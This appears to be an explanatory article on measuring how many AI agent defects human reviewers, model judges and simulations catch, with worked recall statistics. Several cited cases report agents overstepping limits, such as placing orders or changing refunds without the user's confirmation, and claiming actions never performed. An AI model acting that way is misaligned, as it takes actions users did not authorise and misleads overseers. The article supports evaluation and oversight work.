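# Human review, model judges and simulation as ways to evaluate AI agents

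## What is being evaluated, and how a missed defect is counted

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as a search function, a database or a payment system, which it calls over many steps to carry out a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, book travel, write software and operate web browsers. Because an agent takes actions as well as producing text, its mistakes can cost money or corrupt data, and developers try to find them both before and after release. The three main methods are to have people read records of what the agent did, to have a second language model grade those records, and to run the agent with simulated users and tools. The most important measure of each method is the share of the agent's mistakes that it finds, which depends heavily on what counts as a mistake and how mistakes are counted.

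### An order nobody confirmed

Suppose a customer asks a café's ordering agent for a large oat-milk latte and wants to know the total. The café's instructions require the agent to get a clear yes from the customer before placing any order. The agent adds the drink to the cart, quotes $6.50 and places the order in the same step.

A *run* is the full record of that attempt, with its messages, tool calls, tool results and final state. It is also called a trajectory, transcript or trace. For agents that operate a web browser, *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where each o is what the browser shows, each a is an action and each r is the agent's stated reason for it. A *defect* is something the agent did wrong in a run, whether or not it completed the task. Placing the order without a yes is a defect, even though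 the customer wanted the latte and got it.

In a real case from early 2025, Geoffrey A. Fowler of the Washington Post asked Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, to compare grocery prices. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, the agent bought the groceries for $31.43, despite a safeguard that required the user's confirmation. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake. Fowler had not wanted to buy anything, so he noticed at once. The café's defect is much harder to find because the customer has little reason to complain.

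### Outcome and process

The *outcome* of a run is whether the agent did the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it by the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The *process* is everything leading up to the outcome, and it is sound if the agent did nothing wrong. A run can have a successful outcome and a flawed process, or the reverse.

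A failed task does not by itself prove a defect. On the web, agents commonly follow a sound process and still get a bad outcome. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives full process credit to an agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall it has no password for. The outcome is still a failure, because the user has nothing. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) similarly separates questions that merchants' agents at Meta could have answered from questions for which the merchant never supplied the facts.

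An agent can also reach the right result while breaking a rule, as in the café example, and one widely used test can miss this. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent serves customers of an airline or a shop. Success depends largely on a *state check*, a program that compares the final database with the required one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue a return without the customer's confirmation, against the rules, and still pass.

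Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often passing runs contain a defect of this kind. They ran three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 search the transcripts for broken rules, misreported data, actions claimed but never performed and ignored requests. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. In one such run, the customer asked for a refund to a certificate, the system rejected it, and the agent switched to a gift card without asking, but the final database still matched the required one exactly.

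The authors read all 131 of the flagged airline successes and upheld the flag in about 94% of them, so false alarms explain little of the result. They did not do a similar check for violations that GPT-5 missed. Their count also gives a misquoted baggage rule the same weight as an unauthorised payment, so the upper figure is not a rate of serious harm.

### Two ways to grade runs and one way to produce them

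In human review, a person reads the run and decides what went wrong. The reader can compare a customer's remark in the second message with a tool call in the sixth, and can notice a problem that nobody had listed in advance. Lù and colleagues had six specialists review 1,302 web runs and answer three questions about each: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it took needless actions with possible side effects, and whether it kept repeating the same actions. Verdicts like these often become *reference labels*, the answers that researchers treat as correct when they score another method. Reading is slow, so people usually review only a small share of an agent's runs.

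A *model judge* is a language model prompted to do the same job as a human reviewer. It receives the run, or a condensed version of it, with instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. It can grade every run an agent produces. Its verdicts are not necessarily trustworthy, and Anthropic advises developers to calibrate such graders closely against human experts.

Simulation, unlike human review and model judges, produces a run without establishing whether the agent behaved well in it. The developers build a *simulated environment*, with artificial users, tools or databases in place of real ones, and run the agent there. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see, and the tools are small programs that act on an invented database. The conversation ends when this *simulated user* issues a stop signal.

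Human review and model judging grade runs that already exist, while simulation produces new runs that a person, a judge or a state check must still grade. Comparing the number of defects found by simulation and by a model judge therefore makes little sense without knowing who or what grades the simulated runs. Luo and Gao validate their simulated user separately from their judges because a simulator that changes the customer's request without being noticed can make a sound agent look worse or a faulty one look better.

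### Four numbers from one table

Suppose reviewers have labelled 1,000 of the café agent's runs and a model judge has graded the same runs. The figures are invented.

| | Run contains a defect | Run is defect-free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the run | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Judge passes the run | 70 | 855 | 925 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- *Prevalence* is the share of runs that contain a defect: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
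- *Recall* is the share of real defects that the method flags: 30 of 100, or 30%.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that are real defects: 30 of 75, or 40%.
- *Specificity* is the share of defect-free runs that the method leaves alone: 855 of 900, or 95%.

Other measures based on the same four cells include Cohen's kappa, which is agreement corrected for the agreement expected by chance, and the net detection rate, which is recall plus specificity minus one.

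Precision depends on the prevalence of defects as well as on the judge. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs had a defect, a judge with the same recall and specificity would flag 3 of them along with about 50 sound runs, and its precision would drop below 6%. A developer who reads only the flagged runs can calculate precision exactly but can't estimate recall, because the 70 missed defects are among the 925 runs that the judge passed. To estimate recall, someone also has to read runs that the judge passed.

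### Turns, runs, defects and patterns

The table counts runs, but other units are possible. If an agent misquotes a price, forgets a dairy allergy and places an unconfirmed order in a single run, a judge might flag the run only because of the price. The judge's recall is then one out of one when counted by run, but one out of three when counted by distinct defect.

Counting by turn, with a verdict on each of the agent's replies, can miss defects that only show when replies are read together. For example, an agent may ask again for an order number it already has or contradict an earlier promise, yet each reply may look fine alone. Luo and Gao label whole conversations for this reason.

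Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed food-ordering agent much like the café's, and their results show how much the choice of unit can matter. The automatic check on that agent caught 2 of 9 recurring patterns in one batch of conversations. In another batch, it caught none of 23 distinct defects and flagged none of 100 conversations. The paper rightly keeps these figures separate. The count of patterns includes only behaviour that recurs, so its denominator leaves out one-off defects. The zero out of 100 is a flag rate, not a recall, because its denominator includes every conversation, sound or faulty.

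### When "recall" means successes recognised

Many papers on agent evaluation treat success as the positive class, so their "recall" is the share of successful runs that the judge labels successful. Their "false positives" are failed runs that the judge labels successful, which are misses if the goal is to find failures. The recall for failures is therefore the paper's specificity, which equals one minus its false positive rate.

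The share of successes a judge recognises and the share of failures it catches can move in opposite directions. Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge of web runs. On their set of 140 labelled runs, the share of successes recognised (the "recall") fell from 76% to 56%, while the share of failures caught rose from 55% to 90%. A reader who saw only the recall would conclude that the upgrade had made the judge worse.

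When a paper reports the false positive rate, subtracting it from 100% gives the share of failures caught. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a grader that explores the application before it decides. On tasks in AndroidWorld, a test for agents that operate phones, the grader has a recall of 87.9% and a false positive rate of 7.7%, so it catches 92.3% of failures. It counts the 18% of runs it leaves undecided as failures, so some of that 92.3% may be undecided runs.

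Precision and recall alone are not enough for the conversion. With P and R as the precision and recall for successes, and s as the share of runs that succeeded,

recall of failures = 1 − R × (1 − P)/P × s/(1 − s).

One of the better judges tested by Lù and colleagues, built on GPT-4o, identified successful runs with 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. These figures imply that it caught 85% of failed runs if 30% of all runs succeeded, or 64% if half did. Even with the correct success rate, this calculation covers only failed runs and leaves out defects in successful ones. For example, if a run with an unconfirmed order is labelled a success, a judge that passes it is scored as correct.

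### Occurrence times detection

Recall, as defined so far, covers only defects that are present in the runs under examination. A defect that never came up there cannot lower it. To compare methods that examine different runs, one needs a second factor:

end-to-end recall = (chance that the defect occurs in the runs examined) × (chance that the method flags it, once it has occurred).

Software testers have long reasoned this way. The *PIE* framework, described in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020), separately estimates the chances that faulty code runs, that it corrupts the program's data, and that the corrupted data affects the output. A later version, described in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018), adds that the tester must look at the part of the result that is wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating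 Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) divide the problem in nearly the same way for language models at OpenAI. They argue that once the simulated conversations are representative, coverage depends largely on generating enough of them and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour.

The first factor can be very small. If a defect appears in a fraction p of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detectable behaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. At that rate, it takes roughly 100,000 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one case, and a reviewer who reads 500 runs has about a 1.5% chance of seeing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same difficulty, that a model can look safe in a small trial and still produce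 dangerous answers over billions of requests.

For more common defects, the result again depends on whether we count each occurrence or each kind of defect. Say the café agent handles 10,000 conversations a month and places an unconfirmed order in 1% of them. A reviewer who reads 200 at random and recognises 80% of the unconfirmed orders in them will find one or two of the 100 on average, an end-to-end recall of 1.6%. A judge that grades all 10,000 and flags 30% of such orders will find 30. But the reviewer has about an 80% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to show that the agent has this defect. If 30% is the judge's average over many kinds of defect, the judge may flag none of the 100, because a gap in its instructions affects every run.

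With simulation, the first factor depends on what the simulated environment can produce. *Screen Before You Serve (2026)* describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with stand-ins for every tool that changes anything, which leaves the behaviour of the real back-end systems untested. If a slow payment service would lead the agent to charge a customer twice, that defect cannot occur in the simulation, so even a perfect grader would miss it. In τ-bench, the simulated customer may well lead the agent to make the unconfirmed return, but when the final database is correct, the state check cannot flag the defect, though a person or model judge who read the same run could.

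## How people review agent runs, and what they miss

A team that reviews agent runs has to choose which runs to read, what evidence each reader gets, what counts as a defect and how to settle disagreements. These choices limit which defects the team can find, and even experienced readers miss some of the ones they could have found.

### From a sample to a verdict

The team first chooses which runs to review. A random sample of real traffic lets it estimate how common a defect is. Reviewing runs that look suspicious usually finds more defects, but the results don't generalize to the rest of the traffic. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author chose 90 of 180 runs to review, partly based on flags from automatic detectors. According to the paper, the resulting agreement figures apply only to those 90. Two other annotators therefore labelled 40 randomly drawn runs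 without seeing earlier labels.

Each reviewer needs the evidence from the run. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of whether agents can recover from an error, gives reviewers the full conversation, the tool calls with their results, and the agent's policy. Reviewers judge each action by what the agent knew at that moment. They count only the user's own words as consent, so a café agent's statement "as you confirmed" does not count. They answer "Unsure" when the record does not settle a question.

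Reviewers of agents that operate a screen also need to see the screen. Reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) compared screenshots from before and after each action. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave annotators a video of each phone agent's run. Lù and colleagues also let their annotators open the web environment when the screenshots left them unsure.

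A second reader then labels some or all of the runs independently. Wang and colleagues had two to four people label each of their 931 runs and discuss any disagreement. The WebArena-Lite audit sends ambiguous cases to a second review. That saves labour but does little to catch a defect the first reader overlooked, because the run may not seem ambiguous. Luo and Gao describe how, at Meta, a reviewer and a model judge label each sampled conversation separately. A stronger reviewer decides the disputed ones, and top annotators audit a sample of the decisions.

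The rule for combining annotators' labels affects how many errors end up in the reference labels. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a step counts as an error only if all three annotators mark it and give evidence. If each annotator independently spots a given error 70% of the time, all three will mark it only 34% of the time, and at least one will mark it 97% of the time. Requiring unanimity keeps out doubtful calls, but it also leaves out real errors. If a judge later finds one of those errors, it is counted as a false alarm.

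### Open reading and checklists

Someone has to decide which defects reviewers should look for. In *CAVEAT* (2026), which concerns shopping agents, one researcher first read runs without a list of defects and noted wherever the agent departed from the user's request. The notes became a *codebook*, a written set of defect types with definitions. The researcher applied it to all 200 runs, and a second researcher checked the labels. The defect types include adding a priority that the user never stated and forgetting a decisive fact before ordering. A team would be unlikely to list either one before reading any runs.

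Reviewers who use a checklist all answer the same questions, so the team can count the answers and compare agents. But the answers won't show a problem that none of the questions cover. The café's unconfirmed order would pass all three of Lù and colleagues' questions, because the customer got the latte, the order was necessary and nothing was repeated. *SecondChance* includes a question about whether the agent made any change without the user's explicit agreement, which would catch the unconfirmed order.

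Checklists can also lead reviewers to undercount defects. The WebArena-Lite audit has 16 categories of failure, and each failed run gets one primary category plus a free-text note. Reviewers look for the earliest point at which success became clearly less likely because the agent did something, left something out or assumed something without evidence. This is a good way to find out why agents fail, but a run with three defects still gets only one primary label, and successful runs get none. To find new kinds of defect, a team has to keep reading some runs without preset categories after the codebook exists, especially when the agent changes.

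### How two collections of labelled runs were made

Researchers often test model judges against collections of runs that people have already labelled. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with expertise in software engineering and log debugging labelled 148 runs. Agents answered research questions in some runs and tried to fix software bugs in the rest. The annotators went through every model call and tool call in order and recorded each error's location, type, evidence, description and impact. They marked 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per run, with at least one in all but four runs. That rate is partly artificial, because the researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes.

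When people reviewed the existing labels on 63 of the runs in *TRAIL*, they changed the labels on 5.63% of 444 calls in the bug-fixing runs and 5.31% of 697 calls in the research runs, according to the paper's appendix. These figures are better read as revision rates than as evidence of high agreement between annotators, which is how *TRAIL* presents them. The reviewers started from someone else's answers, and two people working separately would probably differ more. There was also little to revise, because only about 29% of calls across the whole collection contain an error. Changes to 5% of calls therefore amount to nearly a fifth of the number of faulty calls.

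Lù and colleagues had six expert annotators, all web-agent researchers, give three yes-or-no answers for each run, 3,906 in total. A second annotator labelled only the runs of a GPT-4o agent on one of the five sets of tasks, and the two annotators agreed on success in 89.3% of those runs. No agreement figure is given for side effects or repetition. When two annotators disagree about whether a run succeeded, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate on these runs was at least 5% before discussion, and higher if both sometimes made the same mistake.

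Wang and colleagues found similar agreement, 88.4%, on whether phone agents succeeded. Agreement is lower when people have to say where a run went wrong. *TRAJDEBUG* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.538 for marking faulty steps in long runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two annotators gave exactly the same answer on 15 of 30 failed runs. The two reviewers in *SecondChance* agreed on all 60 answers, but they had co-written the paper, read only ten conversations, and answered narrow, mostly factual questions.

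### Defects that reviewers overlook

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values*, two annotators looked for mistakes in 30 failed runs. The agent had solved the same tasks on other attempts, so it had presumably done something wrong in many of these runs. Yet one annotator answered "no mistake" for 11 of the 30, and the other for 7. On ten decoy runs, they raised only one false alarm between them. They were cautious about reporting mistakes, which led them to miss some.

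The most direct evidence on working reviewers comes from Meta, where Luo and Gao scored them against audited labels. When label quality was at its lowest, reviewers on one product missed 42% of failed conversations. On another product, they missed 76% of conversations in which the merchant had not supplied a needed fact. Meta investigated both drops in quality, and the investigations reduced the shares missed to 20% and 19%.

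Luo and Gao call the improvements incident recoveries rather than controlled treatment effects. The investigations began because something had gone wrong, so the low figures aren't typical, and part of the rebound might have happened anyway. Another of their comparisons probably comes closer to ordinary performance. It gives precision and recall for completed tasks, which together with accuracy imply that reviewers working without a judge caught about 65% of uncompleted tasks for one agent and 84% for another.

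Experiments with people who use agents suggest some reasons for the misses. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people work with an agent that operates a browser. When the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart, one participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The researchers then designed a new display, and participants found errors faster with it. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Each study had only 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

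In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified the defect when it made a check fail, but when nothing failed visibly, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. A paid reviewer with a codebook may well do better than these users, but many of the defects that matter most in agent runs, including the unconfirmed order, also cause no visible failure.

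### When defects are rare

Most runs of a good agent are sound, so a reviewer may read dozens before finding a defect. People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

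Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They looked separately at how well people can tell targets from non-targets and how much evidence people demand before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell the two apart did not reliably change. Small studies reported the largest shifts in the evidence demanded and may have inflated that average. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, emphasize lapses of attention more.

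Adding reviewers does not always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. This happens because, if each person independently recognises a cancerous cell with probability p, a majority vote of three recognises it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half.

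Epping and colleagues also tested remedies with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The platform mixes in images with known answers and tells people whether they got them right. When 50% of these known images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Another remedy was to ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, then correct the pooled probabilities for people's tendency to guess too low. When 20% of the known images showed cancerous cells, this reduced the pooled miss rate from 28% to about 9%.

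None of these experiments involved agent runs, and no published experiment appears to have varied how often defects occur in the runs people review. The effect may be weaker in agent review, or even reversed. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and reviewers of agent runs rarely learn that. Caruso and colleagues also describe sorting tasks without feedback in which people broadened the rare category to include more borderline cases. Reviewers with a vague definition of "defect" might do the same. A team can test for the effect at little risk by mixing runs with known defects into the queue. Meta already gives its reviewers unannounced test items, though it does so to measure the reviewers' performance.

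### Long runs, missing knowledge and hidden state

Length makes review harder even when all the evidence is there. The raw research runs in *TRAIL* average about 287,000 tokens (word fragments), and the bug-fixing runs about 617,000. Nobody reads that much text closely for every run, but a summary can leave out the one step that matters. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of three condensed displays, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. Long runs also separate a mistake from its consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the step people pick as decisive often comes after the wrong belief first entered a plan or a list of facts.

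Reviewers can't spot other defects unless they have the right knowledge. Luo and Gao give the example of an agent telling a customer that an order will arrive in three days, but whether that is true depends on the merchant's delivery terms. A merchant may also require the agent to ask for an order number before an email address, and a reviewer who doesn't know that rule won't notice when the agent breaks it. This may partly explain why recall fell so low for missing merchant facts, since reviewers have to know what the merchant's records contain to notice an omission.

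The record of a run may be incomplete or wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that 72% of failed runs contained something, before the failure, that contradicted the error, so a careful reader could in principle catch it. The other 28% contained no such contradiction, and the reader may need to look outside the record. The annotators for *TRAIL* did not check anything outside the run, so they could miss a false statement from a web page if the agent repeated it correctly. If the café's payment service charges a customer twice but returns a single confirmation, no reader can detect the error without access to the payment records.

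### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer reads n randomly chosen runs and finds no defects. If a fraction p of all runs are defective, the chance of drawing no defective run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small.

A reviewer who finds no defects in 100 runs therefore still can't rule out a defect rate of about 3%. For a café agent with 10,000 conversations a month, that would be about 300 defective conversations. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the reviewer would need about 3,000 runs with no defects.

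This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every defect. If the reviewer's recall is r, they flag a run with probability rp, and the bound becomes roughly 3/(rn). At the 65% recall implied for one of Meta's agents, 100 apparently clean runs are consistent with a defect prevalence of up to about 4.5%. At 24%, the lowest of the Meta figures, the limit is about 12%. The bound also applies only to the traffic sampled, so 100 clean runs from an earlier version of the agent do not put a limit on the defect rate of the current one.

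## How recall is measured against human labels

Calculating the bound 3/(rn) requires a value for r, the share of defects that the reader of the runs recognises. A developer who relies on a model judge has to get the judge's r from human labels.

### The procedure

The evaluator first chooses a unit to count, usually the run or the distinct defect, and uses it throughout. The evaluator then draws runs at random from the traffic that the judge grades, including runs the judge passed. Some runs can be more likely to be selected than others, but each must have a known, nonzero chance.

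People then label the sampled runs without seeing the judge's output, because a reviewer who has seen it may be more likely to agree with it, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. Zhang and colleagues removed the judge's scores, notes on suspected bugs and final verdict from the transcripts before two annotators labelled them.

If the annotators disagree, another reviewer decides, ideally also without seeing the judge's output. At Meta, according to Luo and Gao, the reviewer who settles disputes between the first reviewer and the judge sees both labels and the judge's reasoning. This corrects labels efficiently but measures recall less reliably, because a persuasive but wrong explanation can lead the reviewer to choose the wrong reference label, and a defect that both the first reviewer and the judge missed creates no dispute to settle.

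Once the human labels are final, the evaluator matches each of the judge's flags to a labeled defect. Suppose the judge flags one of the café agent's runs for a misquoted price, but the price was right and the actual defect was that the agent placed the order without confirmation. The flag is a hit if the evaluator counts by run, but if they count by defect, it is a false alarm and the unconfirmed order is a miss. The evaluator therefore needs a matching rule before seeing any results. The rule must specify which types of defect count as the same, how close the flagged step must be to the labeled one, and that two flags on one defect count once.

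The last step is to report recall with a confidence interval and the counts used to calculate it. Even if recall is counted per defect, the interval has to treat runs as the sampled units, because several defects in one run often share a cause. The *bootstrap* does this. It resamples whole runs with replacement thousands of times, recalculates recall each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

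### Why flagged runs are not enough

Suppose the café's judge flags 200 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers read all 200 and find a real defect in 120. The judge's precision is 60%, but as in the earlier table, the flagged runs alone don't give its recall. The only known defects are the 120 the judge flagged, so dividing 120 by the known defects would give 100%, as it would for any judge with at least one correct flag.

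Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only when the PSA level is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancers in men below it. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that leaving out unverified patients makes sensitivity, the medical name for recall, look too high and specificity too low.

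To estimate the café judge's recall, reviewers also read a random 500 of the 9,800 runs that it passed. They find 10 with a defect, or 2%. Applied to all 9,800, that rate implies about 196 missed defects, so

recall ≈ 120 / (120 + 196) ≈ 38%.

Reviewers have to read the unflagged runs as carefully as the flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 had the reference test, an angiogram, and the researchers used a different standard for the other 74. When positives get the better reference test, both sensitivity and specificity come out too high. The same can happen if a reviewer studies a flagged run knowing the judge's complaint but skims an unflagged one.

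### How uncertain the estimate is

Because the reviewers read every flagged run, the uncertainty in the 38% recall comes from the sample of 500 unflagged runs, which contained 10 defects. The *Wilson interval*, a standard interval for a proportion that works reasonably well with small counts, puts the true defect rate among unflagged runs between about 1.1% and 3.6%. This range corresponds to 107 to 357 missed defects and a recall of 25% to 53%. Halving the width would take around 1,700 readings instead of 500.

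Smaller samples can be badly misleading. If 2% of unflagged runs have defects, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none, and the estimated recall is then 100%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) addresses the same problem in searches for legal documents, where people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to keep the sample small because a small sample is less likely to include something they missed.

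The estimate is also biased upwards in small samples. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. If reviewers sample 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the recall estimate averages 31% over repeated samples. Webber recommends computing an interval by starting with a weak prior on the number of relevant documents in each group, updating it with the sample, and simulating many plausible pairs of totals to see how recall varies. For the café, this method gives nearly the same range as the Wilson interval, but it also works when reviewers sample the flagged runs instead of reading them all.

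A margin of error quoted for a whole sample doesn't apply to recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that "±5% at 95% confidence" is often just another way to describe a random sample of 385 items. In a random sample of 385 of the café's 10,000 runs, only about 12 would contain a defect. Recall would be estimated from only those 12, with a margin of error of roughly 27 percentage points either way.

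### Stratified samples

Reviewers can get more information from the same number of readings by dividing the unflagged runs into groups, or *strata*, with different defect rates. They sample each group separately and scale each result up to the size of its group:

missed defects ≈ sum over groups of (runs in group) × (defects found / runs read).

Suppose the café's judge returns a score with each verdict, and 800 of the 9,800 unflagged runs scored just below the threshold for a flag. Reviewers read 200 of those and find 40 defects, then read 300 of the other 9,000 and find one. The estimate is 800 × 40/200 + 9,000 × 1/300, or 190 missed defects, which puts recall at 39%. Reviewers still read 500 runs in total, but the standard error of the number missed is about 35, compared with about 60 for a simple random sample.

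The one defect from the large group represents 30 runs, so finding a second would have raised the estimate by 30. The group is worth checking even though it yields few defects, because a judge whose instructions don't cover confirmation may pass every unconfirmed order with full confidence, which would put all of those defects in the large group.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) also sample items with higher risk scores more often within each group. They then give each error found a smaller weight the more likely it was to be selected. They tested this method by estimating the error rates of image and tabular classifiers. For an image classifier with an error rate of about 1%, estimates from 100 labels chosen this way had about one-ninth the mean squared error of estimates from 100 random labels.

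The gain depends on how good the risk score is. On a breast-cancer dataset with a poor score, sampling by risk alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while combining it with strata did better. None of these classifiers judged agents, but estimating the defects among unflagged runs is the same statistical problem.

### When the reference labels are wrong

So far the calculation has treated human labels as correct. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label 80 of the food-ordering agent's conversations. One flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common, so they agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%. Because both annotators found no defect in most conversations, chance alone would produce 74% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.61. With so few defects, this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from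 0.33 to 0.83.

Their counts can also give a rough idea of how many defective conversations there were in total. Biologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Here, the first annotator found 8 of the second annotator's 9, which suggests a recall of 8/9 for the first annotator. If the first annotator's 15 flags are 8/9 of all the defective conversations, the total is

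15 × 9 / 8 ≈ 17.

Zhang and colleagues published the counts used here but did not make this calculation. The two annotators found 16 conversations between them, so the estimate implies that together they missed only about one. By the same reasoning, the second annotator's recall was 8/15, or 53%.

The estimated total of 17 is probably too low. The method assumes that one annotator's chance of spotting a defect doesn't depend on whether the other spotted it, but some defects are easy for everyone to spot and others are hard for everyone. If eight more conversations contained a wrong price that neither annotator could check, the counts would still be 15, 9 and 8 and the estimate 17. False alarms, on the other hand, make the estimate too high. Zhang and colleagues report that seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator missed. If the eighth was a false alarm, the estimate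 falls to 15 or 16.

When people miss defects, the judge's measured recall can be wrong, depending on which defects they miss. Suppose there are 100 defects, people find 60 and the judge finds 30, so its true recall is 30%. If the judge does equally well on the defects people found and those they missed, it catches 18 of the 60, and its measured recall is also 30%. If it catches only defects that people also found, its measured recall is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

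Checking the judge's extra flags doesn't fully correct the recall estimate. When the judge catches 18 of the 60 defects that people labeled and finds 12 that they overlooked, adding those 12 to the reference labels gives a recall of 30 out of 72, or 42%. This is too high because the reference now includes everything the judge found but still lacks the 28 defects that both missed.

Labelling errors can make a judge's recall look lower than it is, because an unflagged sound run that people wrongly label as defective counts as a miss for the judge. Zhang and colleagues argue that labelling errors can only hide part of the gap between judge and human, never create one, but this is true only of defects that both overlook. In the café's sample of 500 unflagged runs, if five of the ten supposed defects were really sound runs, the estimated number missed would drop to 98 and recall would rise from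 38% to 55%. Rereading those ten runs takes little work and can change the result more than reading hundreds of extra runs.

### Planting defects

Evaluators can measure recall without searching for missed defects by putting known ones into runs and counting how many the judge flags. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) built 2,904 test runs this way from real coding sessions. A language model edited each session to insert a failure, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion, and a filter removed sessions that no longer looked plausible. Some edits had created a tool result with no tool call before it.

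Apollo Research compared how severely 16 models scored these failures. It did not report recall, but an evaluator can build a recall test the same way. This method is especially useful for rare defects, because the evaluator can plant 100 double charges instead of waiting for them to occur.

Planted defects are hard to make realistic. To plant an unconfirmed order, the café's evaluator can take a sound run and delete the customer's "yes" and the question before it. Planting a forgotten dairy allergy is harder, because the agent's later replies must fit the mistake. If they don't, the judge may detect the inconsistency instead of the defect. Planted defects also cover only the kinds someone thought of, so they can miss the most troublesome gaps in a judge's instructions, which are often unanticipated. In Apollo Research's test, each judge was told which kind of failure to look for.

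Measured recall also depends on the mix of planted defects. Suppose the café's judge catches 90% of misquoted prices and 10% of unconfirmed orders. If the evaluator plants equal numbers of each, the judge's measured recall is 50%. If four out of five real defects are unconfirmed orders, its recall on real traffic is 26%. The evaluator can report recall separately for each kind of defect, then weight the results by how often each kind appears in a human-reviewed sample of real traffic. The weighted estimate is reliable only if the planted defects are about as hard to spot as real ones.

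Apollo Research had several models review and correct the severity labels of its inserted failures, because the intended severity was sometimes wrong. The researchers refined this process until the labels matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases that they checked by hand. They warn that the test is partly circular, because a model judge scores well by agreeing with other models.

### Correcting a defect rate for the judge's errors

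Once recall and specificity are known, a developer can use them to correct the defect rate that the judge reports. The judge's flags include real defects that it caught and sound runs that it flagged by mistake. If π is the true prevalence, then

apparent rate = recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

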